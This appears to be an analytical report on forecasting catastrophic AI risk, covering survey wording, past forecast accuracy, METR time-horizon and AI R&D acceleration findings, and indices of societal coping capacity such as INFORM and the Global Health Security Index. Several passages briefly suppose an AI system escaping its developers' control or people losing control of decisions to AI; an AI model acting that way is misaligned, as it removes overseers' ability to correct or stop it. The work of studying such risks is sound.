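A survey should also collect a first answer from respondents before showing them anyone else's. Karger and colleagues told their respondents that an earlier panel of experts had, on average, expected about 30% of panellists to choose the slow scenario, 48% the moderate one and 22% the rapid one. Some respondents may have started from those numbers and adjusted them. The researchers suspect a similar problem in the economic forecasts, where a prominent chart of past data may have kept answers too close to the historical trend.

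### Wording the coping questions

Coping questions need the same care. "Will society adapt?" has no date and no test. Two optimists could both say yes while one has hospitals in mind and the other has democracy in mind. The following pair covers one hazard, cyberattacks on American hospitals:

| Question | What it measures | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the probability that at least half of US general hospitals will, during 2031, complete an exercise in which staff treat patients for three days without the main computer systems? | Preparation | An independent survey of a random sample of hospitals in early 2032 |
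| What is the probability that, of the US general hospitals that lose access to patient records in a cyberattack during 2031, at least 80% will restore it within three days? | Recovery | Incident reports, which three specialists named in advance review by the end of 2032 |

Respondents should answer each question four times, once with no condition and once assuming each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios at the end of 2030. The outcomes come a year after the capabilities, so respondents are judging how well hospitals would cope with AI that would already exist.

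The recovery question uses the percentage of affected hospitals that recover, because the total number of attacks depends partly on diffusion (how many criminals take up AI). Neither question mentions AI, because investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used it, and because a hospital that can recover from an ordinary attack has some protection against an AI-assisted one.

Asking both questions also reveals more than asking either one alone. Two forecasters who both expect poor recovery under rapid progress would recommend different policies if they disagreed about exercises. The one who expects widespread exercises thinks that attackers will overwhelm even prepared hospitals, while the one who expects few may just think that hospitals won't prepare.

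Hospitals' recovery from attacks would be weak evidence of how well a country handles mass unemployment or an AI system that escapes its developers' control, so a full set needs a similar pair of questions for each major hazard. The recovery question will also be uninformative if very few hospitals suffer an attack in 2031, so the question writer should set a minimum number of attacked hospitals in advance.

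### When one scenario covers many abilities

Each capability scenario combines progress in writing, science, software and robotics, which may not advance together. If AI writes software better than any freelancer in 2030 but still can't clean a kitchen, the world will match the rapid scenario in software and the slow scenario in robotics. Karger and colleagues told respondents to choose the best overall match, but two people could weigh the areas differently. Respondents' written explanations suggest that most of those who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

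The scenarios also set no upper limit on AI capability, so one respondent might picture AI that only just qualifies as rapid while another pictures something far more capable. If the second expects hospitals to cope worse, the two will seem to disagree about hospitals when the difference comes from how capable they imagine the attackers to be.

One remedy is to add questions about single abilities. Karger and colleagues asked about the chance that, by the end of 2030, people could buy a household robot that does at least four of five chores as well as the median person, succeeding more than 99% of the time. A question about society's ability to cope can also name the AI ability that matters most. For hospitals, that would be the ability to find and exploit software flaws, and the question could leave out progress in robotics.

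The lowest scenario can also assume too much progress. LEAP used the same three scenarios in its first survey, and Bouchard objected that even the slow one included robots that load dishwashers, with no option for a future in which AI barely improves. One of the report's researchers replied that "best matching" covered such a future, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Progress since then supports their view for software, since the slow scenario requires AI to handle only half of day-long freelance programming jobs, and leading models now often finish tasks of a day or more. The objection still has some force for robots. Including a scenario with little progress might also have changed the answers, which researchers can test by giving different versions to random groups.

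### What LEAP's percentages meant

A larger dispute was about what LEAP's respondents had estimated. The survey asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

Bouchard pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning the election. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then distinguished three questions that are easy to confuse:

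- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The same person can give different answers to the two questions. Suppose someone thinks that rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress had been rapid and 20% of the time if it hadn't. Their answer to the second question should be 36%, which is the sum of 23% of 90% (about 21%) and 77% of 20% (about 15%).

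The best answer to the third question depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scored answers by their squared error, which rewards people for giving the probability-weighted average of the shares they think possible. In a similar example by titotal, the best answer is about 35% under that rule, but would be about 20% if the score used the size of the error without squaring it.

Few respondents can have worked this out. The full question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. The 23% probably combines answers based on different readings of the question, and nobody can now separate them.

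The researchers corrected the report's wording but defended the question. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so LEAP can score the forecasts and pay for accuracy. They also argued that the report's main findings rested on many other questions. titotal saw merit in both points but recommended asking directly for the probability of rapid progress and adding a scorable question about the panel.

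That is good advice for coping questions too. The hospital questions ask for the probability of reaching a threshold, such as 80% of hospitals recovering in time. If they asked what percentage of hospitals would recover, a respondent who was certain of 60% would give the same answer as one who thought 30% and 90% equally likely.

Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. This wording avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities, but each answer is still a forecast of what experts will say. Respondents had to allow for uncertainty about both AI and the panel's judgment, and their answers don't show how much they allowed for each.

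### Conditions as evidence and conditions as changes

The question "If Congress passes a strict AI safety law by 2028, how likely is a catastrophe by 2040?" also has two meanings. A respondent may treat the law as evidence about the world. Congress might have passed it because of a terrible accident, in which case the risk may be higher than average. Or the respondent may imagine the law added to an otherwise unchanged world and consider only its effects, in which case the risk would probably be lower. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore give opposite answers because they read the question differently.

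Karger and colleagues asked how six policies, including a job guarantee and a basic income, would affect the US economy. Many respondents thought that rapid AI progress would make such policies more likely. A respondent asked about Congress introducing a basic income might therefore assume that AI had already put many people out of work, and blame the policy for those job losses. To prevent this, the researchers told respondents to consider each policy in isolation and to ignore the political or other circumstances that might lead to it.

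The right way to read a condition depends on the purpose. In the formula for total risk, conditions are treated as evidence, because the calculation requires the chance of strong coping in the kinds of world where rapid progress actually happens, and those worlds may have weaker regulators than average. A government choosing a policy needs to know what the policy would change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly argues that ordinary forecasts are of limited use to officials, since knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to show whether a particular decision would alter that chance.

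A question writer can make the meaning clear in one sentence. For the first reading, the question could begin, "Suppose you learn in 2032 that at least half of hospitals ran these exercises in 2031." A respondent can then infer that hospitals prepared because attacks had become worse. For the second, it could begin, "Suppose a private donor pays for these exercises at hospitals chosen at random, and nothing else changes." Answers to the second version shouldn't go into the formula for total risk as if they were answers to the first.

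### Checking whether the answers fit together

Even well-worded questions can get contradictory answers. If a set of scenarios covers every possibility, a person's overall forecast has to lie between their lowest and highest forecasts for the separate scenarios. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% under slow progress, 2% under moderate progress and 4% under rapid progress can't consistently put the overall risk at 5%.

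Karger and colleagues checked for this and several other problems, then emailed people whose answers looked odd and let them make changes. If an overall forecast still lay outside the range, they removed that person's answers about that outcome. For economic growth up to 2030, they removed the answers of three of 69 economists and 106 of 401 members of the public. Cleaning up the answers made little difference to the main results.

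Some of their other checks were much looser. One compared a person's overall forecast with the figure implied by that person's scenario probabilities, but raised a warning only if the gap was more than five times the overall forecast, which is 12.5 percentage points for someone expecting 2.5% growth. A check on AI risk should be far stricter. It should also let people put the scenarios in an unusual order, since someone might reasonably think that moderately capable AI would help attackers more than defenders and that better AI would reverse this.

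A separate analysis of why forecasts differed led to more exclusions. For economic growth up to 2030, the researchers dropped 22% of the AI experts' answers and 7% of the economists'. They had asked people for a range of possible growth rates overall and under rapid progress, but not under slow or moderate progress. They therefore combined those two scenarios into one and calculated what each person's answers implied about it, which for some people was impossible.

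For example, suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and their forecast of growth in that scenario has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The variance is the square of that, or 4, so the rapid scenario contributes 40% of 4, or 1.6, to the overall variance. If the same person's overall forecast has a standard deviation of only 1 point, its variance is 1. The remaining scenarios would then have to contribute minus 0.6, which is impossible because variance can't be negative. The overall forecast is too confident to be consistent with the forecaster's uncertainty about growth under rapid progress.

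The impossible result for 22% of the AI experts may come from the curve the researchers fitted, the experts' beliefs or both. The researchers fitted a symmetrical bell curve to each person's low, middle and high figures for growth. A bell curve poorly represents a lopsided forecast, such as one that growth will probably be 3% but might be 10%.

The exclusions could still distort the findings. An answer is more likely to fail this test if the person gives rapid progress a high probability and is very unsure what it would bring. Removing these people may make expectations of AI progress look more uniform than they were in the full group. If researchers asked for a range under every scenario, they would not have to calculate the missing one. They can also show people the total their answers imply while they are filling in the survey, and ask which number they want to change.

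## Estimating how fast capabilities will advance

A simple way to forecast capabilities is to take a panel's recent forecast and correct it for the errors such panels have made before. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does happen, a 25% chance that it will come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

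How far to move those dates depends on how well people have forecast AI progress in the past.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether good short-term forecasters held particular views about long-term risk.

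By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the results that AI went on to achieve:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
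| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than experts. The same advances in language models led to all four results, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the experts' figures would imply about a one in 500 chance of all four happening.

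The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air. So the tournament doesn't support a general rule that technology advances faster than forecasters expect.

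Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These methods had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat the trend. These results are a reason to use the median when starting from a panel's forecast, and to compare it with a trend line.

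The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so its tournament gives no reason to trust either optimists or pessimists more based on their short-term record. This is less surprising given that a question about a mathematics test involves only a forecast of capability, while an estimate of catastrophic risk also depends on how well society will cope.

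### Forecasts one year ahead

Some forecasts have been much more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score at time of survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
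| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was off by as much as 20 percentage points. These forecasters had some advantages over those in the tournament. They were looking one year ahead instead of nearly three, they had seen the progress since 2022, and most of them worked or studied in AI. We can't tell from the survey which of these mattered most. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later, so we can infer little from a good one-year forecast about who is right about the longer term.

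The same people were less accurate in forecasting AI's effects in the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Many respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmark questions, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, compared with 65% on the questions about revenue and public concern. Seven questions are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that informed people judge their uncertainty about next year's test scores fairly well and are overconfident about what those scores will lead to.

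### LEAP's forecasts so far

One of LEAP's forecasts concerns a measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

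When LEAP's spring survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Newer models have almost certainly passed the experts' forecast. In June, METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it generally beat the early Mythos Preview and completed some tasks that no public model METR had tested could do.

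A trend line would have given a higher forecast than the experts did. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original graph showed task length doubling every four months. At that rate, task length would grow from 1.5 hours in April to more than six hours by the end of December, while the experts forecast just over one doubling. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, but the same trend, starting from Mythos Preview's result, would reach it around October 2026.

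People close to the measurements have also been too cautious. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher now at METR, made forecasts for the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written the following month, she says her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative."

The measure itself has weaknesses that matter for anyone extending the trend:

- METR's older tasks are becoming too easy, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.
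- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the level AI has reached.
- A doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

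In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

In 2025, the median expert surveyed by LEAP gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

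A probability for 2040 also implies probabilities for earlier dates, which readers can check long before then. If a 60% chance is spread evenly over the years to 2040, the chance by December 2026 is only about 8%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, but even 81% implies only about 13% by then. Most of the experts presumably thought the later years more likely than the earlier ones, which would make these figures lower. Progress in mathematics may also be a poor guide to progress elsewhere, because companies can train AI by trial and error on problems whose solutions a computer can check. This works less well for tasks without a clear right answer.

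### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A forecast based on past trends will be too slow if progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

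The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

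METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in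 methods, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates a speed-up of roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

A forecast of twice the old pace would be too low if faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research further, but METR's finding alone doesn't show that this will happen. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. A shortage of computing power hasn't stopped a doubling, but it could still limit a larger speed-up. A forecaster could therefore reasonably bring forward the date of automated research by several years while changing their forecast of what follows much less.

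### Test scores and practical help

In the cases so far, forecasters mostly underestimated AI, but they overestimated how much it would help people do something practical. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with language models and the internet and the rest with the internet alone.

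| | Median forecast of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| With language models | 27% | 5.2% |
| Without language models | 12% | 6.6% |

The difference between the two groups of novices wasn't statistically significant. The percentages correspond to only about four successes in one group and five in the other, so language models might have helped a little or even hindered slightly. But the result is far below the 27% that forecasters expected.

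Forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI, and they wrongly expected AI to more than double that number. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 40% success with language models and 30% without, compared with 16% and 8% for superforecasters. The virologists expected a smaller proportional gain from AI than the superforecasters did, so much of their error came from overestimating how many novices would succeed without it. Experts may find it hard to see how difficult the work is for a beginner.

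The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what newer ones would do. Forecasters have also expected too little from AI in biology. Another panel of biosecurity experts predicted that one important capability would arrive years later than it did. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and it did. A company's risk rating is different from a novice's success in a laboratory, so each needs its own forecast.

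There is a similar gap in office and research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Still, they rated newer models "borderline above the bar," up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

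In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated models' 80% time horizons from their benchmark scores and compared them with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside the companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on how Naam converted one measure into another, but only enormous conversion errors could explain the whole difference.

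The same gap affects judgments of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR's finding at Anthropic is several months ahead of that scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times what the two companies see in practice. Both could be right, since Mowshowitz is judging the speed of research and Naam is judging the length of messy tasks that AI can complete reliably.

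Practical help can still grow as scores rise. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a computer program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a small pilot, and the task had an obvious measure of success. The pilot also compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

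A capability forecast therefore needs at least two estimates, one of what AI can do on a well-defined test and another of how much it helps a certain kind of person do a particular job. The second should always include a forecast of how that person would do without AI. If the worry is that AI will accelerate research, help for experts matters most, while a forecast about misuse may depend more on help for people with little training.

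### Shifting or widening a forecast

It makes sense to shift a new forecast if past ones mostly missed in the same direction, and to keep its midpoint but widen its range if they missed in both. Shifting is appropriate for forecasts of AI test results made two or more years ahead. Widening is appropriate for one-year forecasts of AI's effects on the world, which were too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Ranges that should have contained the answer 80% of the time did so only 65% of the time, and would have to be about a third wider if the errors follow a bell curve.

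For LEAP's AGI forecast, one possible shift uses METR's finding. The experts' median date was 2050, which is 24 years from 2026. If their forecast assumed the old pace of progress, a faster pace would divide those 24 years accordingly:

| Pace compared with before | Where the figure comes from | New median date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | METR's lowest estimate | 2048 |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate with all developers included | 2043 |
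| 1.9 times | METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 2039 |
| 2.9 times | METR's highest estimate | 2034 |

These dates also depend on the new pace staying constant and applying to every ability AGI requires. The evidence on practical work makes the second assumption doubtful.

A more careful correction treats early and late dates differently. AGI by 2039 is most likely if the acceleration continues, so the full correction for a pace of 1.9 could apply, moving that date to 2033. AGI as late as 2065 is most likely if AI remains weak at tasks that need judgment, so that date could stay the same. The median could move half as far as the full correction would take it, to 2044. This gives a 25% chance by 2033, 50% by 2044 and 75% by 2065, an earlier and wider forecast than the original. Other fractions could also be reasonable, but forecasters should state theirs so that others can check how much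 the choice matters.

The formula for total risk uses a probability for each capability scenario, and forecasters can update these with Bayes' rule. Suppose a forecaster starts with 40% for slow progress, 45% for moderate and 15% for rapid. They then judge the recent evidence to be twice as likely if progress will be rapid as if it will be slow, and 1.5 times as likely if it will be moderate. Multiplying each probability by its factor and rescaling to total 100% gives 29%, 49% and 22%. With factors of four for rapid and two for moderate, the result would be 21%, 47% and 32%. For forecaster A, who sees a 20% risk of catastrophe under rapid progress and none otherwise, the overall risk rises from 3% to 4.4% with the first set of factors and to 6.3% with the second.

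It is easy to overcorrect by counting the same evidence twice. The tournament's participants made their forecasts in 2022, and panels have learned from AI's progress since then. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of the impact AI will have by 2040. Adding the full 2022 error to a 2026 forecast would therefore correct again for an error that the panel has already partly corrected. The same applies to METR's finding, because Anthropic's acceleration had been under way for about six months when LEAP asked about AGI.

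A single striking result can also influence forecasts too much. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result of 40.7% before the announcement, and about 10% above it afterwards. The review's author had thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast.

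Forecasters can overcorrect towards slow progress too. Most of the people whom Parry and colleagues surveyed answered again after learning the results of the laboratory trial. Their new median forecast was that 7% of novices with language models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. This was a large drop from 27%, based on about four successes with models that were already out of date.

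## Estimating society's present capacity to cope

To estimate how well society can cope, a forecaster has to start with a particular hazard, such as criminals using AI to shut down hospitals' computers, because measures that protect hospitals from hackers do little to protect an election from fake videos.

### From a capability to its damage

In the chain of events that Bernardi and colleagues describe, this hazard begins when a company develops a model that can find flaws in software and criminals get access to it. They use it to break into a hospital's network, staff lose access to patient records, and some patients die because their treatment comes too late. Once criminals have the model, society can still act at three points:

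| Type of measure | What it reduces | Examples for attacks on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The number of attacks | Agreements between countries to track down and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | The share of attacks that succeed | AI tools that find and repair flaws; networks for sharing warnings |
| Remedy | The damage from each successful attack | Backup systems, practised repair plans, compensation |

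The expected damage is the product of the three quantities in the middle column. Suppose criminals attempt 200 serious attacks on hospitals a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If avoidance, defence and remedy each cut their own quantity by 20%, the damage would fall to about $51 million. But if AI let criminals attempt twice as many attacks and succeed twice as often, it would rise to $400 million. Backup systems and repair plans would then have to prevent three quarters of the damage from each successful attack to bring the total back to $100 million.

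Some measures are hard to classify. Bernardi and colleagues count punishment as avoidance, even though it comes after an attack, because the threat of it deters attackers. A backup system mainly limits damage, but it may also deter attacks, since a hospital that can restore its own records has less reason to pay a ransom.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards on AI systems will probably fail to prevent some incidents, so societies also need to invest in stronger infrastructure and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats.

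Remedies differ a lot between hazards. After serious election manipulation, a government can hold the vote again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. If people lose control of important decisions to AI systems, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove the harmful systems from their roles, but this works only if the agencies still have the power to do it. A country that is well prepared for attacks on hospitals could therefore still be badly prepared for a loss of control.

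Society also has to keep its measures up to date. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, and carry them out while measuring whether they work. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, for example, funded work on protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely. Measuring results may be harder for AI than for smoking or climate change, because AI often contributes to harm indirectly.

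### What Australia's figures show

A forecaster needs data to estimate the strength of these measures. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, by Gandhi and colleagues, sorts possible indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that expose a country to harm. Coping capacity, in the paper's narrower sense, covers immediate response and recovery, and adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over the longer term.

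They tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. Some of the results for cyberattacks were:

| Group | Indicator | Result for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Internet use | 97.1% of people |
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more employees that had suffered a cyberattack | 30.5%, compared with an average of 19.5% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
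| Coping capacity | Developers on the code-sharing site GitHub | 1.8 million, the 19th most in the world |
| Coping capacity | National response | A government centre that handles incidents around the clock |
| Adaptive capacity | Rating in the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index | Top tier |
| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies that met required security practices in 2024 | 15% |

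It is hard to tell from these figures whether Australia is well prepared. Gandhi and colleagues say the main problem is the lack of a baseline, because they hadn't defined adequate resilience or collected the same data for other countries. They therefore didn't calculate an overall score and only named areas where Australia could improve, such as medical stockpiles and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

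Several indicators are ambiguous. Australian businesses may report more attacks because criminals target them more often, or because the businesses are better at noticing attacks. Most developers on GitHub aren't security specialists. For chemical and biological attacks, one indicator is the B minus that the AI model Claude gave Australia's response plan when comparing it with a NATO standard.

The 15% figure is the most informative in the table because it compares what government bodies do with what they are supposed to do. It also shows that a top-tier rating can mislead, since a country can have good policies that its agencies don't follow. A forecaster can create a similar baseline for hospitals by choosing a target, such as restoring patient records within three days, and finding out how many hospitals meet it.

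Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI, but decided that nobody had yet defined the hazard well enough to assess a country's capacity to deal with it. Optimists and pessimists about loss of control therefore have even less data than those who disagree about cyberattacks.

### Combining indicators into a score

Some indices combine many indicators into one number. INFORM does this for the risk of humanitarian crises and disasters in 191 countries. The United Nations Development Programme has coordinated INFORM since January 2026, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre leads the scientific work. The index uses this formula:

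Risk = (hazard and exposure)^(1/3) × (vulnerability)^(1/3) × (lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

This is the same as multiplying the three scores, which run from 0 to 10, and taking the cube root. If a country scores 4 on all three, its risk score is 4. If its hazard score doubles to 8, its risk rises to about 5, and the country would have to halve either its vulnerability or its lack of coping capacity to get back to 4. If any score is zero, the risk is zero, because a cyclone, for example, can't cause a disaster where nobody lives or in a country that could cope with it perfectly.

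The formula shows that a growing hazard requires better coping just to keep risk constant. But INFORM scores aren't probabilities, and a score of 8 doesn't mean that a disaster is twice as likely as at a score of 4. In an introduction to disaster research, Nathaniel Cooke warns that such formulas show the components of risk and aren't meant for calculating it. In the formula for total risk, an INFORM score can't replace P(k|c), the probability of each level of coping capacity in a given capability scenario.

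The parts of the index also overlap. In *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024) found a correlation of 0.77 between vulnerability and lack of coping capacity, so each accounts for about 59% of the variation in the other. Socio-economic vulnerability was more closely correlated with lack of coping capacity than with the vulnerability score it is part of. Both scores may largely reflect how rich and well governed a country is. The audit came from the research centre that leads INFORM's scientific work. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek judged the index statistically sound overall, but they said that statistical soundness alone doesn't show that an index measures the right thing.

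INFORM uses the same vulnerability and coping scores for every hazard, which would be a particular problem for AI. It counts internet use as coping capacity, because people who are online can receive warnings and ask for help. Gandhi and colleagues count it as a vulnerability to cyberattacks, because a country that relies on digital services has more to lose. Both choices are reasonable, so an index that treats all AI hazards alike would be wrong about at least one hazard.

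### Did preparedness scores predict deaths from COVID-19?

The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether scores like these predict how countries cope. In late 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was about 40.

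Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared these scores with a ranking of 36 OECD countries by cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of May 15, 2020. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th, while New Zealand, which had tied for 35th in the index, came first. Across all 36, a higher preparedness score went with a somewhat worse result. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reported that neither preparedness measure in its title was correlated with countries' death rates or with how quickly they detected the disease.

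These early comparisons relied on poor data. The figures that Abbey and colleagues used gave a recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand and less than 1% for the United Kingdom. Countries with good health systems also record more of their cases and deaths, and tend to have older populations, who were much more likely to die of COVID-19. Both differences make well-prepared countries look worse than they were.

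Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, adjusted for under-reporting and age and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times). Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that up to the end of 2021, rich countries had recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. After adjustments for under-reporting, age and income, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a 16% lower death rate in the first 100 days of a country's outbreak. After 300 days the difference was 10%, though the data were by then just about consistent with no difference.

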